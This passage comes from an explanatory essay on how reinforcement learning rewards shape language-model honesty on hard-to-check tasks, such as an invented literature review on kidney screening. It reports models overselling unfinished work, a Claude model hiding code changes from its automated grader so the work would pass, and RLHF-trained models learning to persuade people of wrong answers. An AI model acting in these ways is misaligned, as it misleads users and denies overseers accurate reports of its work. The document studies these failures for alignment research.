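# Training honesty on hard-to-check tasks: what is lost when prompts with unreliable rewards are left out

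## How models are trained by reward, and which tasks are hard to check

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Developers turn it into a usable assistant partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, something scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some questions, nobody can score the answers reliably, so a developer may leave those questions out. This keeps the model from learning bad behavior from unreliable scores, but training also never directly rewards the model for honesty on those questions.

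A hospital might ask a model to read the published studies on a new blood test for early kidney disease and judge whether the evidence justifies screening everyone over fifty. Two kidney specialists would disagree about the answer if one trusts large observational studies and the other wants trials that follow patients for a decade. The model reads sixty papers, but they define "early disease" in incompatible ways, and it fails to put their results on one scale. It can report this and add that any recommendation it makes is close to a guess. Or it can leave out the failed step and write four fluent pages that end in a confident recommendation. Without spending several days checking, a reader could hardly tell those pages from a competent review.

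The hospital example is invented, but real models have behaved similarly. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. Greenblatt saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check. The post relies mainly on one demanding user's experience with two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is good evidence that the behaviour occurs but weak evidence of how common it is now.

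### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of what a model does after this stage alone. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly names George W. Bush, but then continues as a web page might, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

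Developers then fine-tune the model on examples. The model still predicts the next token, but now on carefully prepared questions with good answers, and it learns to answer questions. Each example gives it one text to imitate.

Reinforcement learning drops the model answer. The developer supplies a prompt, the model writes several responses, a judge gives each one a score, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that the better-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert points out that this works on whole responses, and that it also shows the model what to avoid. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

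$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's response and $r$ is the reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective": it stands in for what people want and can come apart from it. The developer chooses both $r$ and $D$. A prompt outside $D$ contributes nothing to the sum, so a model's behaviour there depends on what carries over from the prompts inside it.

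Current models still go through these stages. Anthropic (2026) says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then given "substantial post-training". Post-training usually means all training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computing since DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularized rewards from checkable answers. By Lambert's figures, R1 used 147,000 hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

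### Who or what gives the score

The original judges were people. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are too slow to score every response in a long training run, so developers collect a stock of these comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The standard version gives each response a number $r$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

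If raters choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, the reward model learns to score A about 2.2 higher. If they split evenly, it learns a gap of zero, and training doesn't push the model toward either answer. The gap would be close to zero if two kidney specialists disagreed about screening, but if two busy raters both liked a confident bluff, the reward model would learn to score the bluff clearly higher.

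A program can also provide the reward, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code to see whether it passes its tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that a reward model trained on preferences applies almost anywhere but can be opaque, while a program's result is reliable but requires an outcome that a machine can check. Even then, the program checks only what someone wrote it to check. Anthropic reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work, so that the work would pass.

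No such program exists for clinical advice, scientific exposition or creative writing. Developers increasingly use rubrics for these tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026). A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model marks the response against each item, and a formula combines the marks into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the model doing the marking. A rubric for the kidney question might require the review to cite the main trials, discuss their limits and give a clear recommendation. The bluffed review could satisfy every item. Its four pages never mention the failed attempt to reconcile the studies, which is the one fact that would discredit it.

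### What "hard" can mean

People call a task hard when a model struggles to do it, when people struggle to do it, or when nobody can tell whether the result is any good. Only the difficulty of checking directly affects whether a reward is reliable, and a task can be hard to do but easy to check, or the reverse.

The Riemann hypothesis was hard to prove, but a computer can check the proof. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the help of Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing logical arguments that a computer can verify. No human could read it all, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that nobody needs to, because a small section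 of code called the kernel uses basic axioms to check the argument for gaps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. They also had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than following the argument.

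So a machine can take less than a day to check a solution to a problem that specialists failed to solve for more than 150 years. But only the proof's validity is this easy to check. A kernel cannot determine which of the proof's ideas matter for the rest of mathematics. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that no conventional explanation of the argument exists yet, and that Alpöge thinks much of the code may be unnecessary.

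Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example that it is much easier to sign your name than to work out whether a given scribble is your signature. The kidney review is partly like this. Any current model can produce four plausible pages in minutes, but a specialist who wanted to know whether to trust them would have to redo much of the reading.

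A task is expert-hard if it strains or exceeds the judgment of specialists in its field. It is hard to check if the available judges cannot reliably tell good work from bad. The Riemann proof was expert-hard but easy to check once it was written in Lean. The kidney question is both expert-hard and hard to check.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sort tasks by how well people can judge the results. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their worry is safety research done by AI agents, but the sorting applies much more widely. They take the spectrum from crisp to fuzzy from Leike and then divide the fuzzy end:

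- Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result is one, and so is writing the code for an experiment.
- Easy-to-supervise fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but people judge the results well anyway. It is difficult to specify what makes a picture contain a bus, and almost anyone can see whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing here too.
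- Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues place many research tasks here, and drawing conclusions from a disputed literature is a natural candidate.

If raters made independent mistakes, a developer could hire more of them and average their scores. Averaging does not remove systematic mistakes, because the raters share them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have marked down a paper that denied the aether existed, and a larger panel would have done the same with more confidence.

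Physics recovered because experiments eventually gave an answer that did not depend on the panel. Some tasks have no such check, or none that anyone would want to wait for. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by Charlie Griffin of the same institute, suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be partly what makes a task fuzzy. A hospital could learn whether screening was wise by screening everyone for ten years, but if it was unwise, patients would already have been harmed.

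The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Bowkis and colleagues observe that work that looks crisp is full of judgment calls. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Difficulty also depends on the judge, since a task can be easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else. A developer who hires general raters therefore has more hard-to-check tasks than one who hires doctors. "Hard to check" is also somewhat broader than "hard to supervise" in the sense above, since it includes tasks whose judges err at random or are programs or models. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a similar range of research, from work where the only question is whether a number went up, through normal science, to conceptual research.

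### Honesty is not correctness

A judge who cannot tell whether the kidney recommendation is right might still care whether the model was honest about how it got there. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty. A model is accurate when what it believes is true, and it lies when it states something that differs from what it believes and intends the listener to accept it. A model that sincerely recommends screening because it misread the evidence is honest but wrong. If screening later proves to be the right policy, the four bluffed pages had a correct conclusion but misrepresented the support for it.

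Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a language model's "belief" as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that answer stays consistent across related questions. To test for lying, they first give the model a reason to say something false about a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press release for a client with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and count the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief.

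Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, though it also gave slightly more wrong answers. On MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, the newer model stuck to its beliefs less often than the older one.

MASK excludes lies of omission by design, including the one in the kidney case. Every sentence in the bluffed review might match the model's beliefs, but the review is still dishonest because it leaves out the step that failed. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a wider definition that covers such omissions. It requires both self-knowledge, which includes awareness of one's limits, and self-expression, the faithful reporting of what one knows. Honesty here means saying what one believes, including about one's own failures and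 doubts.

Under that definition, honesty is a disposition, a stable tendency in how a model behaves, whereas a capability is something the model is able to do. The two can be hard to tell apart from a model's behavior alone. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty, acknowledges that inconsistent answers may come from dishonesty or inability, and that its tests do not distinguish between them. A follow-up question sometimes helps. Redwood Research's post describes Claude Opus 4.5 skipping parts of a large task and then reporting it finished. When asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not. It could evidently assess its own work well enough to answer correctly, but it lacked the tendency to volunteer that answer. Greenblatt allows, however, that the model may not have been readily aware of the omission until someone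 asked.

On easy tasks, a developer can catch that omission and train against it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, argues that the difficulty is ensuring that models behave well for reasons that still hold in situations people cannot check. If developers leave prompts out of training when they cannot trust the rewards, will a model that learned to be honest on checkable tasks also be honest on the ones left out? If it might not be, how could anyone train that honesty, or find out that it is missing?

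## Why prompts with unreliable rewards are left out of training

A developer who drops a prompt gives up whatever the model could have learned from it. Dropping it makes sense if the model would have learned very little from the rewards on that prompt, or learned something bad. Which of these applies depends on how often the judge is wrong and whether its mistakes are biased in one direction.

### How accurate judges are on hard comparisons

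Language models used to be poor judges of difficult answers. JudgeBench, a test from 2024, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did little better than guessing. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 350 of the pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both picked the correct answer 93.1% of the time. Small reward models, which are practical to run on every answer during training, are less accurate. One from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 94.0% on RewardBench, a test with more ordinary comparisons, but 71.1% on JudgeBench. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) measured a similar drop for another model in the series, from 97.6% to 76.4%.

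JudgeBench questions are hard, but each has a known correct answer that a strong model can often work out. When a question has no known correct answer, researchers can only compare the judge's judgments with those of experts, and the experts' judgments with each other.

The best AI judges do well on legal tasks. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, while most models trained specifically as judges scored between 67% and 78%. Two people who independently judged a sample of the pairs agreed on 79% to 84% of them, depending on how ties are counted. The benchmark overstates how well the judges perform, because it includes only pairs with a clear gap in quality and excludes those where a human checker disagreed with the automatic score. Claude Opus 4.7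 scored 91.8% when given a reference answer, but no one has such an answer for the kidney question.

Medical judgments are less settled. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Three language models made the same comparisons. They mostly picked the same winner among the four systems under test but ordered the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians and 0 means no relation, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27, and GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20. A ranking of four systems is a coarse measure, and other medical results look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13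 studies with median agreement of 83% between model judges and experts. In one study, however, a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority only 51% of the time.

Experts agree least when judging research. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of machine-written AI research reports to 50 people with relevant graduate degrees or expertise. Two experts judging the same pair agreed on which report was better 58% of the time, and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

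Experts' accuracy can be roughly estimated from how often they agree. If two experts independently pick the better report with probability $a$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Agreement of 58% corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%. This estimate is probably too high, because mistakes that experts share raise their agreement without making them more accurate. Under the same assumption, the GPT-5.5 judge would be about 95% accurate, which is hard to believe. The judge and the experts may have some preferences in common, or the sample of ten report pairs may be too small.

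Literature reviews are the closest match to the hospital's request. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared draft reviews on topics they knew well. Rankings by ordinary language-model judges correlated with the researchers' rankings at only about 0.47. Calibrating a judge on the researchers' choices raised the correlation to about 0.78, roughly as consistent as the researchers were with each other. Detailed criteria can also help. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, and language models applying those criteria agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. But an expert in the subject had to write new criteria for every prompt.

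Some judges perform only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues asked three judges, the best of which was GPT-5.4, whether 200 free-form responses contained made-up claims, without giving them a source to check against. The judges matched the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, though some of those labels may be wrong, since the team found many mistakes in another part of the same dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports 55.2% accuracy for GPT-5 on everyday chat prompts when it scored each answer separately, counting ties as half right. Ties were common because GPT-5 gave many answers the same score. When it compared two answers directly, on a different sample of pairs, it matched the reference 81% of the time.

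A judge's accuracy on expert work can be near 50%, but this is not typical. Many of the measured comparisons fall between 60% and 87%, and accuracy can change a lot depending on how the developer asks the question. Whether a judge with 70% accuracy is good enough for training depends on what kind of mistakes it makes in the other 30% of cases.

### What random mistakes do

Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 if it considers it correct and 0 otherwise, and is right with probability $a$ whatever the answer says. Let $r$ be 1 for an answer that really is correct and 0 for one that is wrong. A correct answer then earns 1 with probability $a$, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability $1-a$, so

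$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,r$$

With $a = 0.9$, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. With $a = 0.55$, they earn 0.55 and 0.45. With $a = 0.5$, both earn 0.5, so the reward carries no information about correctness.

Random mistakes therefore shrink the advantage of being right, from 1 to $2a-1$, but they don't reverse it while $a$ is above one half. In principle the developer can make up for them with more data. A single reward has variance $a(1-a)$, so the difference between the average rewards of $n$ correct and $n$ wrong answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{2a(1-a)/n}$. For the true gap to be twice that error, the developer needs

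$$n = \frac{8a(1-a)}{(2a-1)^2}$$

answers of each kind. Near $a = 0.5$ the top of the fraction barely changes, so the number grows roughly as $1/(2a-1)^2$. It is about one at 90% accuracy, 10 at 70%, 200 at 55% and 5,000 at 51%.

A judge that is right 70% of the time is quite usable if its mistakes are random. At 55%, the developer needs about 200 answers of each kind to learn what one or two would reveal with a reliable judge, and at 50% no amount of data is enough.

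### How scaling makes noise as loud as signal

The expected reward leaves out how large each training update is. GRPO, a standard training algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give its formula. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

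with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a program checks eight attempts at a mathematics problem and finds four correct, the rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives correct answers an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Now suppose the model writes eight equally good kidney reviews and a judge scores each 1 or 0 at random. If four reviews get a 1, the advantages are again +1 and −1. The training update is just as strong, but it pushes the model toward whatever the four lucky reviews had in common.

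Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. A reward model that cannot tell the reviews apart might still score half of them 2.01 and the other half 2.00. This gap is tiny, as it should be when raters split evenly, but after the division the advantages are again +1 and −1. Unless all the rewards in a group are the same, the average squared advantage is 1 (ignoring the tiny constant), regardless of how accurate the reward model is.

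Over many prompts, random pushes point in different directions and should largely cancel, but they still move the model about. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested what happens in practice by training two small models on correct rewards and on random ones. The results on a mathematics test and a test of multi-step reasoning were:

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
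|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

Random rewards helped Qwen at mathematics, where it was already capable. Wu and colleagues suggest that almost any training can activate a skill that is already strong. In the other three rows, random rewards made the model worse. Expert-hard prompts are more like those three rows, because the model often lacks a dependable skill for training to bring out. But both models are small and date from 2024, and random rewards on every prompt are a harsher condition than noisy rewards on a few prompts in a large, mostly reliable set.

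### When the judge likes confidence

Now give the judge a bias. Suppose it adds a bonus $b$ to any answer that sounds confident, and let $c$ be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for one that is openly unsure:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,r + b\,c$$

With $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.2$, being correct is worth 0.1 and sounding confident is worth 0.2.

| Answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|
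| Correct and confident | 0.75 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.65 |
| Correct and openly unsure | 0.55 |
| Wrong and openly unsure | 0.45 |

A confident-sounding wrong answer now earns more reward than a correct one that admits doubt. This happens whenever $b$ is larger than $2a-1$, the reward for correctness. With $a = 0.9$, correctness is worth 0.8, and the same bonus does much less damage. A judge may favor confidence equally on easy and hard prompts, but that preference outweighs correctness only on the hard ones, where correctness adds little reward.

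The model can also earn the bonus much more easily than it can get the kidney evidence right. Getting the evidence right takes skill it may not have, but it can leave out the sentence about the failed step on any prompt. More data doesn't help, because extra answers only teach the model more clearly that confidence raises the reward.

The best-known demonstration with human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers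 and to write faulty code that was harder to check.

Later results suggest that the problem has shrunk for some judges and remains for others. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, the wrong answer was sometimes more elaborately written than the right one. GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well on those pairs (90.1%) as on pairs with matching styles (91.8%), but the Skywork reward model scored only 70.6% on the pairs with the more elaborate wrong answer. Physicians may also favor longer answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, all four systems won more accuracy comparisons than they lost when their answer was the longer one. Longer answers may sometimes be more accurate, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a test that holds the content fixed.

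GPT-6 Astra's resistance to style is also easiest to show where someone knows the right answer. Where nobody does, pooling several judges is a rough test for shared mistakes, because independent mistakes should partly cancel. Feng and colleagues pooled language-model judges on the clinical questions, and the pooled rankings still had almost no correlation with the physicians' rankings (−0.07 on average). This is consistent with the judges making similar mistakes, but a ranking of four systems is too coarse to prove it.

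### Filtering by the judge's confidence

A developer with an unreliable judge doesn't have to drop whole categories of work. The judge can report how sure it is, and the developer can keep only the prompts it seems able to grade:

1. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt.
2. The judge picks the better one and gives a probability that its choice is right.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, say 0.9, the prompt stays in training with the judge's verdict as its reward.
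4. If it is lower, the developer drops the prompt or sends it to a better judge.

Li and colleagues tested the last two steps as a way to save money on evaluation, and the steps worked well on ordinary comparisons. Their cheap judge, JEV, returns probabilities and no text. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra was right 94.4% of the time. When JEV's confidence was lower, those figures fell to 67.7% and 75.0%. A developer who dropped the lower-confidence items would remove most of the bad rewards and less than a quarter of the items.

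A judge that does little better than guessing can be harmless if its confidence scores are correspondingly low. Nandakishore tested a judge that was near chance on several benchmarks and was initially badly overconfident. After Nandakishore recalibrated it on a separate set of examples, a rule designed to preserve a stronger judge's accuracy passed 92% to 100% of the items to that stronger judge. In training, where no stronger judge may be available, the same rule would discard almost all the items, which is right when the judge's verdicts are close to random.

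But the filter checks the judge's confidence, which can differ greatly from its accuracy. The three judges that were near chance on free-form responses reported average confidence between 0.91 and 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would let through a verdict of average confidence from a judge that is right barely more than half the time. JEV's confidence on those responses was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so a stricter threshold would not have helped. The best judges have a milder form of the problem. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident in a quarter of its mistakes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%. The filter can therefore keep a prompt like the kidney review, where a judge confidently mistakes a bluff for competent work.

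Keeping a prompt only when two judges agree helps little if both judges are weak. Two judges that are each right 55% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on about half the prompts and be right on 60% of those, so the developer loses half the data for a gain of five percentage points in accuracy. If both judges favor confident answers, they will agree in rewarding a bluff. Li and colleagues report that in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

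Ye and colleagues use disagreement in a more promising way, by having the two judges check different things. For each mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer and a second model scores every step of the reasoning. Among correct answers, training keeps those with the best-scoring steps. Among wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the worst-scoring steps, and it balances the two groups as far as possible. This is meant to avoid rewarding correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which Claude judged to be 26% of the correct answers in one sample. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helped only modestly. The method also relies on a program that has the correct answer.

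Instead of dropping a prompt, the developer can give it less weight. If the judge gives a well-calibrated probability $p$ that its preferred answer is better, the natural weight is $2p-1$. A verdict at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, one at 0.55 gets 0.1, and a pure guess gets 0. The developer has to apply this weight after dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in the group by 0.1 before that step would also multiply the standard deviation by 0.1, so the two would cancel and the update would stay the same size. Like the confidence filter, down-weighting doesn't protect against a judge that is confidently wrong, because its verdicts get nearly full weight.

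### Filtering by the model's success rate

Other filters ignore the judge's confidence and look at how often the model succeeds. Their purpose is efficiency. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the computing that went into writing them is wasted. DAPO, a widely used training recipe from 2025, drops such groups. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, extend the rule:

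1. The model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem.
2. A correct answer in the required box earns 1, a wrong answer in the box earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The algorithm calculates the share of attempts that reached the highest reward in the group.
4. A problem enters the current round of training if that share is above 0 and no more than one half.
5. A problem with a share above 0.8 counts as mastered, and the algorithm removes it for good.

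The rule concentrates training on problems the model sometimes solves but usually fails. Zhang and Stratos found that this worked better than only removing groups with equal rewards. Problems that are too hard can return to training once the model has improved.

Such a filter can remove many prompts. When Wu and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles with a similar rule, early batches sometimes contained no usable puzzles because the model got every one wrong. When too few puzzles remained, the researchers duplicated them to fill the batch.

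Dropping a prompt on which all eight of the model's attempts fail loses little for capability, because there is no correct solution to reward. But the model could still have said that it failed. Seven attempts might end in an invented number and the eighth in a plain statement that the model found no solution. Grading for honesty would clearly separate the eighth attempt from the others, but the filter drops the prompt because all eight are graded as incorrect.

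The small reward for using the box makes this worse. An honest admission of defeat without a boxed answer gets 0, while a wrong number in a box gets 0.1. Suppose four attempts box a wrong number and four admit defeat. Under the published formula, the wrong numbers have the highest reward in the group and make up exactly half of it, so the prompt stays in training and pushes the model toward wrong numbers. If the code counts only correct answers as successes, it drops the prompt instead, and the admissions still go unrewarded. Zhang and Stratos were training a model to solve mathematics problems, nearly all of which have solutions, and a small reward for correct formatting is common.

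Success-rate filters also fail to catch random rewards, because rewards may vary when the judge is guessing, not only when the model sometimes succeeds. If a judge flips a coin for each of eight answers, the chance that all eight come out the same is 1 in 128. The ReNCE rule would keep 63% of the prompts that this judge grades, and a rule that drops only groups with equal rewards would keep more than 99%. The equal-rewards rule would still drop any problem that the model always gets wrong, even if a reliable program grades the answers.

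### The case for leaving prompts out

Since all these filters are imperfect, a developer might prefer to drop any prompt whose judge has not proved reliable. The case for this is strong, because teaching a model nothing is better than teaching it the wrong thing. If a judge scores a confident bluff above an honest account of failure, each such prompt trains the model to be slightly more dishonest, and leaving the prompt out prevents that. The Redwood Research post already mentioned attributes the overselling that Greenblatt saw partly to bad grading of this kind.

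A model uses the same parameters for kidney questions as for everything else, so a habit of hiding failed steps could also spread to work on which it had been honest. The developer would have trouble noticing, because the judges that rewarded the habit in training are often also used to evaluate the finished model.

The developer also loses less than it seems by leaving these prompts out. Detecting the same difference takes well over a hundred times as many answers with a judge that is 55% accurate as with one that is 90% accurate. The developer could use that computing on prompts with reliable rewards, where the model can learn both to do the work and to report it truthfully. What it learns may carry over to the hard prompts.

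Finally, leaving a prompt out is easy to reverse, while a tendency to bluff is harder to remove once training has instilled it. A developer can restore the prompt once a good enough judge is available, and judges' accuracy on JudgeBench rose from near chance to 93% in about two years.

The case for leaving a prompt out is strongest when the judge's bias is larger than the reward it gives for being right. It is much weaker when the judge is right 70% of the time and makes mostly random mistakes, since such a judge needs only about ten answers of each kind. But a developer usually can't tell which sort of judge it has, because measuring the bias requires the trustworthy grades that are missing, so leaving the prompt out is the cautious choice. The argument also assumes that the judge must grade the whole answer, but a developer might find a separate way to reward honesty on the same prompt.

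### What laboratories are known to do

Some companies publish their filters. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba chose prompts for training a model that answers questions about images. The team used a language model to check the prompts and excluded those with damaged images or seriously ambiguous questions. They then had the model being trained attempt each remaining prompt eight times, and kept only the roughly 5,000 prompts on which it both succeeded and failed. During training, another language model decided whether each answer was correct. This process deliberately excludes seriously ambiguous prompts, which are one kind of unreliable prompt, and also excludes prompts that the model always fails, because those produce no update.

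Much less is public about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose their training prompts. They probably drop some, since their researchers know that bad rewards teach bad behaviour and filtering is common in published work. But developers also use rubrics and language-model judges to train on clinical advice and other work that no program can check, so they don't leave out everything that is hard to grade. Outsiders don't know how many hard-to-grade prompts these companies drop, or whether they drop them because the judge is unreliable or because the model never succeeds.

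## What the model does not learn when those prompts are left out

A hospital may still ask the model the kidney question after it has been left out of training. The model then answers with habits it learned on other prompts, because no reward taught it to admit a failed step on a question like this one. Such a class of prompts is a coverage gap for honesty, meaning that people use the model on these prompts but training does little or nothing to directly teach it to be honest on them.

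To make this exact, take a class of prompts $C$ that makes up a real share of use. Let $q$ be the share of training prompts that belong to $C$. Then compare honest answers to those prompts with dishonest answers that are otherwise just as good, and let $\Delta$ be the average amount by which the reward favours the honest ones. If $q$ or $\Delta$ is zero, training gives no direct push toward honesty on $C$. Three versions of the gap are worth separating:

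- Absent prompts: the developer trains on nothing from $C$, so $q = 0$. Unreliable rewards are one cause. Another is cost, since Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that a developer may be unable to train on enough tasks that take months to complete or need very expensive equipment.
- Correctness-only rewards: the prompts are in training, but the judge scores only whether the final answer is right, so $\Delta = 0$. A review that hides a failed step and reaches the right recommendation earns as much as one that reports the step.
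- Untested prompts: the developer's evaluations of the finished model leave out $C$ as well. This changes nothing about what the model learns, but the developer doesn't find out how it behaves there.

Training can both reward only correctness and leave out some prompts, and these two problems need different fixes. Adding a grade for honesty helps with the first problem, but it does nothing for prompts that training never includes.

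A reward for correctness can even make $\Delta$ negative. A lucky guess sometimes earns a point, while an honest admission of failure never does.

The overselling that Greenblatt saw may not show what happens when prompts are left out of training. The Redwood Research post suggests that bad grading caused most of it. If so, the hard-to-check tasks were in training, and the model was rewarded for work that looked good to the judge, whether or not it was good. The overselling would then be a reason to leave such tasks out, and only weak evidence of how a model behaves on prompts that training never included. Greenblatt does suspect a gap in evaluation, guessing that Anthropic's tests cover very hard tasks in long, fully autonomous runs less well than they cover typical use.

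### The argument in five premises

The argument that leaving prompts out has a serious cost combines points that several authors made separately, often about safety research or about more powerful future systems:

1. Rewards are least reliable on expert-hard prompts.
2. Leaving those prompts out removes direct training of honesty on them.
3. Honest behaviour on the remaining prompts does not settle how the model behaves on the missing ones.
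4. On the missing prompts, dishonesty is more likely and people catch it less often.
5. It is hard to verify that honesty carried over to the missing prompts.

If all five hold, a developer who trained honesty only on reliably graded prompts has little basis for assuming the model is honest on the others, though it may be.

Premise 1 is true by definition for hard-to-check prompts, but it needs evidence for expert-hard prompts. Judges did much worse on research reports than on questions with known answers, which supports the premise. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because the task was expert-hard but a computer could still grade the result. So the argument applies only to expert-hard prompts that are also hard to check.

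Premise 2 is true by definition, because a prompt outside the training set adds nothing to the sum that reinforcement learning maximises. The premise is limited to "direct" effects because training on other prompts can still affect how the model responds to the omitted one.

Premise 3 needs only a possible counterexample. One model could report every failed step, while another reports a failed step only when a grader could discover it. They would behave identically wherever the reward is reliable, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. Good behaviour on those prompts therefore doesn't show that a model will also report failures a grader couldn't discover. Only experiments can show which of the two models training tends to produce.

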